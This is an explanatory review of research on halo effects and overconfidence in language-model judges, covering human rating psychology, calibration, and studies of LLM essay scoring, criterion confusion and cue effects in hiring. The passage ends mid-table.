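# Halo Effects and Overconfidence in Language Model Ratings and Self-Evaluation

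## What halo and overconfidence mean, and how models are asked to rate

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Schools, companies and AI laboratories use them to score essays, review code, sort job applications and grade the answers of other models. Researchers call a language model that scores or compares pieces of work an LLM judge (LLM is short for large language model). When a model assesses its own answer, attempt or ability, they call it self-evaluation. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people make the same sort of ratings. They found a halo effect, in which an overall impression or one attribute influences the rating of a different attribute, and overconfidence, which is confidence in excess of accuracy. Researchers now test language models for both.

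Suppose a school gives a model a student's essay and asks it to score the argument, evidence, organisation, style and grammar from 1 to 5. The argument is excellent, but every other sentence contains a grammar mistake. The model gives 5 for argument, evidence and organisation, and 4 for style and grammar. The school then asks how likely each score is to match the score a panel of experienced teachers agreed on, and the model answers "95%".

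The quality of the argument could have raised the grammar score, which would be a halo effect. The model's 95% confidence could have been too high, which would be overconfidence, but one essay cannot show this. Over a hundred essays, the school collects 500 scores. If the model's confidence averages 95% and only 350 of the scores match the panel's, its accuracy is 70% and its overconfidence is 25 percentage points.

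The grammar score needs more care. Students who argue well often write clean sentences too, and the part of the agreement between scores that comes from the essays themselves is the true correlation. To look for halo, the school could leave every grammar mistake in place, make the argument worse, and see whether the grammar score falls. (A model that gives 4s and 5s to everything, strong or weak, has a different fault. Its severity, the tendency to score everything low or high, is too low.)

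### Halo in human raters

The psychologist Thorndike (1920) named the halo effect in *Error in Psychological Ratings*, a study of how army officers rated their subordinates. The army's scale covered five qualifications, including physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and general value to the service. For each qualification, the rater gave the subordinate a number by comparing him with officers already placed on the scale from low to high. Raters were instructed to consider only the qualification being rated, "totally disregarding all the others".

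Raters do not seem to have managed it. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, reports Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated .58 with those for leadership, .64 with those for character and .51 with those for physique, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related in young men, but the figures alone cannot show how much of the agreement is halo and how much is true correlation.

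Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, went further and argued that correlations cannot show that the effect exists. Pleasant people might be better looking on average. Or a rater's tastes in personality and looks might be related. For example, a football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes wit and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both raters' scores for likability and looks will correlate, even though neither score influenced the other. Only an experiment that changes the overall impression while holding the attribute fixed can show whether the impression affects how people rate the attribute.

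A Belgian psychology lecturer with a marked accent answered the same questions in two filmed seven-minute interviews. He was warm and respectful of students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan saw one version and rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale. The average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most of those who saw the warm version found his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but very few of the cold group did.

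The instructor may have smiled more when playing warm, which could have affected the ratings. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed 34 other students the films without sound, and their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. This answers the objection for appearance and mannerisms, but not for his accent, which these students couldn't hear.

The students were unaware of this effect. Most of those asked said that how much they liked the lecturer had not affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version reported the opposite influence, saying that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. A rater's own account of whether halo affected a score is therefore poor evidence, and there is no obvious reason to trust such an account more when a language model writes it.

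Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak halo from a strong one. In the weak form, the rater assumes good things about attributes on which there is little information, or reads an ambiguous word such as "impetuous" more kindly when it describes someone likeable. In the strong form, the rater has enough information to judge the attribute separately, but the overall impression still changes the rating. Essay marking tests the strong form because the marker can read the whole essay. They cite a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay higher when they believed its writer was an attractive woman rather than an unattractive one, especially when the essay was poor. Nisbett and Wilson did not count this as halo in the strict sense, because the experiment varied one attribute rather than the overall impression, and the students rated the writer's work rather than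 the writer. Research on language models mostly uses the wider definition, which covers both kinds of effect.

### Overconfidence and its three meanings

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US Department of Defense, sets out the standard that most later work uses to assess confidence. A judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that turn out true equals the probability the judge gave them, so that 80% of the statements given a probability of .8 are true. If only 70% of those statements are true, the judge is overconfident, and if 95% are true, the judge is underconfident. A single case can't show that a judge is miscalibrated, because .7 may have been a sensible probability for a statement that turned out to be false. But if a judge gives .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them are true, the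 judge is clearly miscalibrated.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments in 1977, which Plous describes in *Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter. In one task, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time and on average 68% confident. In another, they read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted which would rise and which would fall. They were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. People choosing between two options have little reason to state a confidence below 50%, so when accuracy is near 50%, as it was on both tasks, almost any error in confidence is overconfidence. The gap was smaller on general-knowledge questions, where people knew more. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* reports average confidence of 72.4% on these, with 63.8% of answers correct. Once accuracy passed about 80%, people often became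 underconfident.

Weather forecasters are an exception. They attach probabilities to their forecasts every day and then see the weather, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated.

Thirty years on, Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pointed out that psychologists had been using one word for three things:

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes he got five answers right out of ten, and got three, has overestimated his score.
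- Overplacement is rating oneself higher relative to others than the results warrant, as when a student guesses that she came top and half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is too much certainty about what one knows. Ask people how long the Nile is, and for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, and fewer than half of the ranges do.

These come apart, and on hard tasks overestimation and overplacement even run in opposite directions. People overestimate their score on a hard quiz and yet wrongly think they did worse than everyone else. On an easy quiz they underestimate their score and wrongly think they did better. Moore and Healy explain both with a single piece of arithmetic. Before the quiz a person expects some score *m*. Afterwards she has a rough feeling *y* of how she did, right on average but noisy. Her best estimate lies between the two:

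expected score = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she leaves on the old expectation. Take a ten-question quiz on which she expected 5. It turns out hard, and everyone, herself included, scores 2. With *w* at 0.4 (a figure chosen for illustration) her estimate of her own score is 3.2, which is too high. She has less to go on about her classmates, so her estimate of them stays closer to 5. With a weight of 0.7 it is 4.1. She has overestimated herself by 1.2 points and also placed herself below people who did exactly as well. If everyone scores 8 instead, the same weights give 6.8 for herself and 5.9 for the others, and both errors change sign.

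A perfectly rational person would make the same errors, and vanity plays no part in them. Overestimation on a difficult test therefore doesn't show whether the test-taker, human or model, would also overrate its rank.

In most studies of overestimation and most tests of language models, the person or model answers each question and then gives the probability that the answer is right. Moore and Healy note that this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right is both at once. From here on, "overconfidence" without further description means the two combined, measured as average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, when the difference is positive.

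### Forms of rating

The essay example uses scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. This format is well suited to studying halo because a judge can give one piece of work several sub-scores. Scores can also reflect how severe a judge is, so two judges may agree on which essays are better and still differ by a point on every one.

Developers often ask a model to choose between two texts instead of scoring each one. Severity then has no effect, because a judge that scores everything low must still pick one. The choice ranks the texts but does not show whether either is good, and it can depend on their order in the prompt. Halo can still occur, for example when a judge asked which text is clearer picks the one with the better argument. If the judge wrote one of the texts, it may also show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own writing.

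The third form is a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a piece of code passes or an answer is correct. When the correct verdict can be checked, overconfidence is easier to measure with this form than with the others.

The format of the confidence question also matters. Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguished two formats. In the first, people choose between two options and say how sure they are, which limits answers to between 50% and 100%. In the second, people are given one option and asked for its probability, which allows any answer from 0% to 100%. Two experiments on the same model can differ only in which format they use.

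### Stated confidence and token probability

A researcher can get a model's confidence in two ways, and the simpler is to ask for it. If the model writes "95%", that number is its stated confidence, which some papers call verbalized confidence. This works with any chatbot, and the question can be about one score, a whole essay or an hour's work. But the model produces the number as it produces any other text, and nothing in the procedure makes "95%" match how often the model is right.

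The other way is to read the token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one its output layer gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the output layer gives "Yes" .83 and "No" .15 just before a judge writes its verdict, a researcher can take .83 as the model's confidence in "Yes". If the judge is giving a score instead, and the probabilities are .1 for "3", .6 for "4" and .3 for "5", the researcher may report the most probable score, 4, or the weighted average, 4.2.

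Token probability also has limits. Some companies do not release it for their models. A long answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording is not the probability that the answer is right. If the model first writes out reasoning that concludes the code fails, the "No" that follows may have a probability close to 1 because the model has already written its verdict. The two readings can therefore disagree for the same answer, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

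Both also depend on how the developer trained the model. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then tunes it to follow instructions and please raters. Typically, the developer trains it on examples of requests with good replies. People then compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more probable (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Post-training changes the model's output probabilities as well as its style, so a measurement made before post-training may not hold for the resulting chatbot.

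### What counts as a bias

To establish that a model's ratings are biased, one has to state a norm and show that the ratings depart from it in the same direction over many cases. A model giving an essay 3 where a teacher gave 4 is not enough evidence, because the teacher may be wrong. Agreement with teachers doesn't rule out bias either, since human markers show halo effects too, and a model could match them perfectly by reproducing those effects.

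The norm for halo is that a score should not change when nothing relevant to it has changed. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct score. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used the same principle to test for various biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In one test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must choose what share of a budget to spend on a promotion, in steps of ten from 0% to 100%. A second version of the prompt is the same except that it first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The correct share is unknown, but an arbitrary number should not affect the answer, so a consistent shift is a bias. They ran 30,000 tests on 20 models of that time and found each of 30 biases in at least some models. Many tests are needed because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions,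 so one shifted answer may be chance.

When researchers cannot hold everything else fixed, they sometimes use a statistical model to remove the effect of the work's quality from the scores. They call the remaining correlation residual halo, and the accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the statistical model.

Overconfidence is judged by comparing confidence with results. Gigerenzer (1991) raised a serious objection to this norm in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. He argued that most so-called errors of probabilistic reasoning, including overconfidence, violate no law of probability, and that psychologists had chosen a narrow norm and ignored the difference between a single case and a frequency. He has a point, since someone who is 90% sure of one answer and turns out wrong has broken no rule. But people who use a model's confidence care about frequencies. A school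 that sends a teacher only the scores with confidence below 90% needs to know how many of the others are wrong, and calibration is the right norm for that purpose, whatever one thinks of single cases. The norm also has to specify what counts as a correct result. In the essay example it is agreement with the panel, because that is what the school asked about, so if the panel marks inaccurately, a perfectly calibrated model will predict inaccurate marks.

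The choice of questions can also make people or models look biased. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about deceptive items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people get wrong with some confidence. A short test full of such items makes almost anyone look overconfident. A benchmark built from questions that models get wrong may make a model look overconfident too.

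Measuring a bias well does not explain it. "Halo" and "overconfidence" are names for patterns in ratings, and psychologists coined them to describe people, who have likes and dislikes. Malberg and colleagues suggest that human biases probably reach language models through training on human text and human feedback. That is a reasonable guess, but their tests were not designed to check it. One simpler possibility is that earlier scores influence later ones. The model in the essay example writes its five scores one after another, and each score becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. A 5 for argument could therefore raise the grammar score without the model forming any overall impression of the essay. Asking for each score in a separate conversation would prevent this. If the grammar score still fell when only the argument got worse, there would have to be another cause.

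## Halo across the separate criteria of one rating

The usual argument for halo in a judge is that its sub-scores correlate more strongly than the qualities they are meant to measure, so one impression must have spread from score to score. The correlation between sub-scores is easy to calculate, but the correlation between the qualities themselves is hard to establish. The quality of an essay's argument or grammar can only be measured by having someone score it, and that person's scores may contain halo too.

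### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

Suppose that across a class's essays, the quality of the argument and the quality of the grammar each have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely something is spread) and correlate at 0.5. A judge with no halo scores both, with a random error of variance 0.5 in each score. The two scores vary together only as far as the two qualities do, so their covariance is 0.5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance of a score:

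0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33

A second judge makes the same random errors and also forms an impression of each essay, unrelated to its argument or grammar, which moves both scores up or down together. If that impression has a variance of 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the covariance and 0.5 to the variance of each score:

(0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50

The second judge's scores correlate exactly as strongly as the qualities do, but half of the scores' covariance comes from halo. Even a researcher who knew the true correlation could not detect the halo by comparing it with the judge's.

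Comparing a model with a teacher can mislead in the other direction, making the model appear to have more halo when its ratings only contain less random error. If neither has any halo, a teacher with a random error of 0.5 produces a correlation of .33 between criteria, while a model with a random error of 0.1 produces a correlation of 0.5 / 1.1, or .45.

Some gaps between model and human correlations are too wide to be explained by random error in the human scores. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries of news articles on four qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the summary agrees with the article) correlated at .979. Human scores for the same two qualities correlated at .315. Agreement among the human raters was .659,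 where 1 is perfect. If that is a fair measure of the reliability of their scores, correcting for random error would raise .315 only to about .48.

Even so, a correlation of .979 does not prove halo. The human raters gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. GPT-4 may also have misread the criteria, treating "coherence" and "consistency" as synonyms.

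### Severity is a different fault

A judge that takes 20 points off every sub-score is severe, but its sub-scores correlate just as they did before. Severity can still look like halo when a researcher pools scores from judges who rated different essays, because harsh judges give low scores on every criterion and mild judges give high ones. This difference between judges raises the correlations between sub-scores, as the shared impression does in the arithmetic above. Researchers therefore have to remove the effect of severity before they look for halo.

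Models differ surprisingly in how severely they mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, treated 12 models from four companies like a panel of human markers. The models scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which gives up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, an older public collection. Each model scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the scores.

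Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than the human markers on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. All 12 models' scores correlated with the human totals at between .47 and .56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not have seen these differences in severity. Two trained people marked every English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. After allowing for the wider spread that chance alone produces among eleven models than between two people, Sunkavalli estimated that the variation among models was 8 to 15 times that between the trained markers.

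This matters most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, failed 56% of all the essays when their human scores would have passed them. Measuring the model's average error on 100 human-scored essays and subtracting it from the model's scores cut this to 10%, though another 16% then passed when they should have failed. The correction also has to be measured again whenever the model changes. The average score for the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. The models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays, showed no such pattern in a third, and were harsher on weak essays in the fourth.

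People have trouble with severity too, and models can do better. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, compared GPT-5-mini with human raters from an earlier experiment. Workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images. Each rater saw how many a worker got right on one page of ten, along with the average and spread for all workers, and then estimated the worker's percentage for the whole task. When the human raters knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus, they rated the same result about 10 points higher, while GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change. The model's ratings were also closer to the workers' actual percentages, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 points with one.

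The bias in that experiment was leniency. Each worker received a single rating, so halo could not spread from one criterion to another. The model's advantage also seems to depend on having an objective result to work from. When Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to sort the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies into fifths by performance, it put only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth. Managers in firms also rarely use the lowest ratings.

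### Taking the quality of the work out of the scores

To look for halo in the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli used many-facet Rasch measurement, a statistical method that exam boards have long applied to human markers. It assumes that a score depends on a few separate things, which simply add up. For each pair of neighbouring scores on the scale, such as 120 and 160:

log (probability of the higher score / probability of the lower) = quality − severity − difficulty − round − step

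Each essay has a quality, each judge a severity and each criterion a difficulty. The "round" term accounts for differences between the three times each judge scored the essays, and the "step" term accounts for some points on the scale being harder to reach than others. The two scores are equally likely when the right-hand side is 0, and the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower when it is 1.

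A computer estimates quality, difficulty and severity together from the full grid of scores, then calculates the score to expect from each judge on each criterion of each essay. Suppose the expected scores from one judge are 110 for grammar and 130 for argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. The differences, +50 and +30, are the residuals. (In practice one also divides each residual by the amount of variation the model predicts.) If the method's assumptions hold, residuals are random, and a judge's residual on one criterion should be unrelated to its residual on another. If they rise and fall together over hundreds of essays, something other than quality, difficulty and severity is affecting the scores. The average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria is its residual halo.

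The method has two limitations. First, it gives each essay only one number for quality, although a student can be good with language and poor at argument. If two competencies are both about language, their residuals will correlate even for a judge with no halo. Second, residual halo reflects only impressions that one judge has and the rest of the panel does not. If every judge overrates essays with, say, an impressive opening, the estimated quality of those essays goes up, and nothing shows in the residuals.

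For the 12 models on the Brazilian essays, mean residual halo was .264. The individual results, with severity in points relative to the human scores, were:

| Judge | Severity | Correlation with human total | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 high | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 23 low | .50 | .49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 low | .53 | .16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55 low | .49 | .38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 low | .51 | .15 |
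| Nova Pro | 63 low | .51 | .38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 101 low | .51 | .15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 127 low | .55 | .22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 137 low | .52 | .19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 low | .56 | .22 |
| Nova Lite | 148 low | .47 | .25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 189 low | .53 | .20 |

Nova 2 Lite came closest to the human scale but had the most halo, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge and had less than half as much halo. Correcting a judge's severity would therefore not reduce its halo, and a judge that looks well adjusted on average may still give sub-scores that mostly repeat one another.

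The raw correlations between sub-scores would not have revealed any of this. They ranged from .48 to .79 for the models and from .54 to .74 for the trained markers of the English essays, and Sunkavalli warns that they mostly reflect true correlation between the criteria.

### Do models show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli had preregistered a comparison with trained human markers. Nobody knows who marked the Brazilian essays, so the human figures came from two sets of the English essays, where trained markers had scored separate traits. The markers' residual halo was between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other, with an average of .148. The plan was to count the models as worse if their residual halo exceeded that average by more than .10, and it was .116 higher.

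That result is fragile. It barely clears the margin, averages two very different groups of markers, and compares models marking Portuguese essays on five competencies with people marking English essays on other traits. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the same traits on the same English essays as the human markers, and estimated halo for the models and people together. The result reversed, and no model exceeded the more halo-prone human marker on either set of essays. On the first set, the models ranged from .07 to .36 with a median of .19, and the two human markers had .36 and .47. On the second, the models ranged from .27 to .58 with a median of .37, and the humans had .53 and .59.

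The same human markers had residual halo of .00 to .26 in one analysis and .36 to .59 in the other. A likely reason is that the two analyses estimated each essay's quality from different sets of raters. With only the two markers, much of each marker's opinion of an essay is absorbed into its estimated quality and so doesn't appear in the residuals. With 11 models added, the estimate mainly reflects the models' ratings. A person who likes an essay more than the models do then has positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo. If this is right, the second analysis was biased against the humans because the models outnumbered them.

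Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone runs a preregistered comparison on the same essays. Sunkavalli also discloses running the second analysis only after the first had produced a result unfavourable to the models and a reviewer had objected to it, and acknowledges that a favourable first result might have gone unchecked. There is currently no good evidence that models show more halo than trained people, and the evidence that they show less depends heavily on the method of calculation.

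### Whether judges can tell the criteria apart

Another approach is to ask what a judge's score for one criterion adds to its overall score. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 English essays, nearly all by learners in Asia, which 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects. They combined the scores of the 12 most consistent raters into a reference score for each aspect. They then had three models score each aspect in a separate prompt, and score the essay overall in a prompt that did not mention the aspects.

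The table gives the correlation between each of these scores and the reference score for the aspect named at the top. The last two rows are for one human rater picked at random for each essay.

| Judge | Asked to score | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | the aspect | .85 | .81 | .34 |
| GPT-4.1 | the whole essay | .93 | .92 | .91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | the aspect | .75 | .77 | .46 |
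| Qwen 2.5 72B | the whole essay | .74 | .76 | .75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | the aspect | .81 | .82 | .55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | the whole essay | .76 | .77 | .72 |
| One human rater | the aspect | .74 | .72 | .70 |
| One human rater | the whole essay | .76 | .76 | .75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the logicality reference better than its logicality score did. The other two models' aspect scores predicted the references slightly better than their overall scores did for complexity and logicality, but much worse for willingness to communicate. A developer who validated a judge by correlating its logicality scores with human ones would get an excellent result even if the judge never considered logicality.

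This happens because the human reference scores hardly differ from one another. The overall reference score correlated at .99 with complexity and at .98 with the other two. Averaging over 12 raters removes most of each rater's random error and private impressions, but not an impression they all share. The raters were also told to score each essay overall before scoring its aspects, which can easily produce halo, so the reference scores may contain a good deal of it. That casts some doubt on the worst number in the table, GPT-4.1's .34. The model may have misinterpreted what willingness to communicate means in an essay, or it may have separated that criterion from overall quality when the human raters did not.

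Bannò and colleagues propose a test in which knowing a student's overall quality doesn't help the judge. They convert each aspect's scores to a common scale, average the student's scores across the ten aspects, and ask which aspects fall well above or below that average. A judge that gives every aspect the same score cannot find these outliers. They grade judges with F0.5, which combines the share of flagged aspects that are real outliers with the share of real outliers that the judge flags, and gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. A judge that flags every aspect scores about 12 out of 100.

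GPT-4.1 averaged 34 at finding weaknesses, compared with 31 for one human rater, 31 for Llama and 28 for Qwen. Llama averaged 36 at finding strengths, compared with 35 for the human rater and 32 each for GPT-4.1 and Qwen. All these scores are somewhat inflated because each uses the cut-off that worked best on the same essays. The models were still well above 12, so their scores contain some information about the separate aspects. They were about as good at this as one trained person and, on average, worse than two. GPT-4.1 scored only 16 at finding weaknesses in willingness to communicate.

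### Damaging one quality at a time

None of this shows that one quality of a text affects the score for another. Showing that requires changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people. The most thorough attempt, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now several generations old. Hu, Gao and colleagues made 18 edited versions of each of 1,000 short texts, such as summaries of conversations. Each edit was meant to damage one quality. One summary, for example, says that Josh wants to buy a tablet and that Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. One edit misspells several words. Another has Brian call Apple the best brand, which contradicts the conversation but leaves the grammar intact.

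GPT-3.5 scored the original and edited versions on 11 criteria, one criterion at a time. Contradicting the source lowered the score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points on average, as it should, but it also lowered grammaticality by 2.78, fluency by 2.80 and simplicity by 2.54. Misspellings lowered grammaticality by 3.65 and coherence by 1.16. Putting the sentences in the wrong order, which does damage coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15.

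Hu and colleagues had 40 human annotators judge, on a sample of the texts, which criteria each edit ought to affect. With detailed definitions of the criteria, the annotators' answers matched the intended pattern 94.4% of the time. This weakens the objection that a misspelled text really is harder to follow. The objection is even weaker for the contradictions, because it is hard to see how a factual error could make a sentence ungrammatical.

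GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text, did worst at both.

In the essay example, a 5 for argument might raise the grammar score just because the model had already written the 5. In this experiment, the effect appeared even though the model gave one score at a time and had no earlier score to copy. Some of GPT-3.5's written explanations suggest how it arose. The model explained each score before giving it, and when asked about fluency, it sometimes discussed unrelated faults.

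Earlier scores also seem to affect later ones, though the evidence is thinner. Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for all four scores of a summary in one reply and moved coherence from first place to last. Agreement between its coherence scores and the experts' was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when it came second, .359 third and .368 fourth. The order of the questions shouldn't affect the answer, so this is a small fault. Agreement doesn't show the direction of the error, so these results do not show that the coherence scores moved towards the scores before them.

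None of the works discussed here repeats the editing experiment on the models of 2026. The older results establish that a language model's scores can show halo in the strict, causal sense, but they are a poor guide to how much halo a current model has.

### A separate call for each criterion

In an exploratory test added after the main study, Sunkavalli tried separate calls as a remedy on 125 of the Brazilian essays, using the six models in the lowest price range. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of the six models.

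About half of the residual halo remained with separate calls. These calls share only the essay and the general instructions, so one score influencing the next cannot explain what remained. Part of it may be true correlation between the criteria that a single number for quality does not capture. The rest may come from an impression that the essay creates again in each call, as the contradictions did with GPT-3.5.

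Some of the halving in residual halo could also come from noisier scores. A model's output varies somewhat from call to call, so when five scores come from five calls, each has its own random error, which lowers the correlations between them, as the first worked example showed. Finding out whether separate calls make the scores better requires checking them against an outside standard.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran such a check on much newer models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. In September 2026, they had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge 1,021 pieces of work, including learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, against criteria that people had already scored. Each model judged the work once with a separate request for each criterion and once with all the criteria in a single request. Nine sets of material and three models gave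 27 comparisons of accuracy between the two methods.

In 16 of the comparisons, the two methods were equally accurate to within five percentage points, and in seven the result was inconclusive. Scoring all criteria together was more accurate in two of the other four, both on ELLIPSE, a set of learners' essays, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It was less accurate in the remaining two, by 5.3 points for Luna on a set of answers to questions from Reddit and by 4.5 for Gemini on a set of chatbot replies. Only the two gains on ELLIPSE remained statistically significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

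The gains are probably related to severity. Luna had been scoring the essays 1.28 levels too low on average, and this shrank to 1.05 with all the criteria in one request. Its accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell on cohesion, from 44.6% to 32.6%. The method clearly affects the scores. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of all the items when the method changed, compared with 14% of a sample when the same whole-list requests were repeated. But these changes did not make the judging better or worse overall. The two runs were also eight days apart, and the companies could have updated the models in between.

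Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy, not halo, so their results do not contradict Sunkavalli's. Separate calls could reduce halo without changing accuracy. For example, correctness and overall helpfulness correlated at .94 in the human scores for the chatbot replies, so a judge that based both scores on one impression would lose very little accuracy there.

Halo can even make scores more accurate. Go back to the first judge in the worked example, who has random error but no halo. Since argument and grammar correlate at 0.5, a good argument is some evidence of good grammar, and a marker who wants to be right as often as possible should use it. Measuring everything from the class average, the best estimate is:

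grammar = 0.625 × grammar score + 0.125 × argument score

and the same with the two swapped for argument. These estimates account for 69% of the variance in the true qualities, against 67% for the original scores alone. They also correlate with each other at .64, well above the true .50. This is the reasoning of Moore and Healy's rational quiz-taker. But the grammar estimate goes up when only the argument improves, so by the definition used here it is halo.

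The estimates are less accurate for students whose abilities are uneven. A student who is two points above average in both argument and grammar will on average get an estimate of 1.5 above for each. A student who is two points above in argument and two below in grammar will on average get one above and one below. The error on each criterion is half a point for the first student and a full point for the second, and teachers ask for separate scores because of students like the second.

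Other remedies have done little. Hu and colleagues explicitly told the models to consider only the criterion being scored, as the army had told its officers in Thorndike's study. They also had the models list relevant faults before scoring, check their own evaluation for strictness and revise it, and read the definitions of the other criteria. Each of these helped a little in places, but none had a generally significant effect. Longer definitions made scores on different criteria somewhat less alike, but did not stop irrelevant edits from lowering the scores. For a school that needs separate scores, separate calls are still the best-supported choice. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, separate calls cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as a single request, although there were about five times as many of them. The difference was small because much of a model's output is about the individual criteria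 either way.

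## Halo from looks, prestige and other irrelevant cues

Editing a text to damage one quality may also damage another. A second kind of experiment keeps the work the same and changes something that accompanies it, such as a photograph of the applicant, the name of an investor or a comment at the top of a program. The quality of the work then cannot explain any difference in the ratings. Landy and Sigall used this method when they attributed the same essays to attractive or unattractive writers.

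The design avoids the problem of true correlation, but it needs a premise of its own: the cue must carry no information about what the judge is rating. An applicant's looks are no evidence that she can program. A photograph of her soldering a circuit board might be. (The author's identity can be a cue too, even when the author is the judge itself, which belongs with the later discussion of judging one's own work.)

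In 2024, Malberg and colleagues included a simple halo test among their 30 bias tests. The control prompt presents an asset and asks the model to rate one of the asset's attributes on a seven-point scale. The other prompt is the same except that it also describes a separate attribute, either favourably or unfavourably. A shift in the rating towards that description counts as halo. In most of their tests, they divide the shift by the larger of the two ratings, so a rise from 4 to 6 scores .33 and a fall from 4 to 2 scores .50. The 20 models averaged .34 on the halo test, compared with −.02 for random answers.

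WizardLM-2 8x22B had the highest average score, .53, and Llama 3.2 1B the lowest, .14. Llama's low score is weak evidence that it is less biased, because it failed to pick an option in a third of all the bias tests. The cues in the halo tests may also be relevant to the ratings. GPT-4o filled in the details of each scenario, and Malberg and colleagues checked only ten of the halo tests by hand. If a model rates a product's durability higher after reading that the maker's customer service is excellent, that may be halo, or it may be a reasonable inference that the company is careful.

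### Photographs and hobbies in job applications

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, tested the effect of the kind of information recruiters find when they look applicants up online. They invented a technology start-up with three vacancies and had GPT-4o write résumés of medium and low quality, with made-up universities and employers so that no famous name could affect the scores. Each model answered ten questions about an applicant's competence on a rating scale, and Kim and colleagues added up the ratings. The models then rated the same résumés with either eight to ten sentences about a hobby or a social-media-style picture added. An image generator kept each applicant's attractive face the same while changing the surroundings, so the experiment tests the effect of settings rather than looks.

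Hobbies made little difference to most models' totals. GPT-4o's total moved by less than a point for each of the 20 hobbies. Llama 3.1 8B lowered its total for every hobby, from 0.7 points for water sports to 4.7 for baking, while Llama 3.1 70B raised its total for every hobby by up to 1.2 points.

Pictures had larger effects. The table shows the change in the total for four of the eight models and three of the 25 settings. A 2-point change in the total is a fifth of a point per question.

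| Judge | In an office | By the ocean | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.9 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
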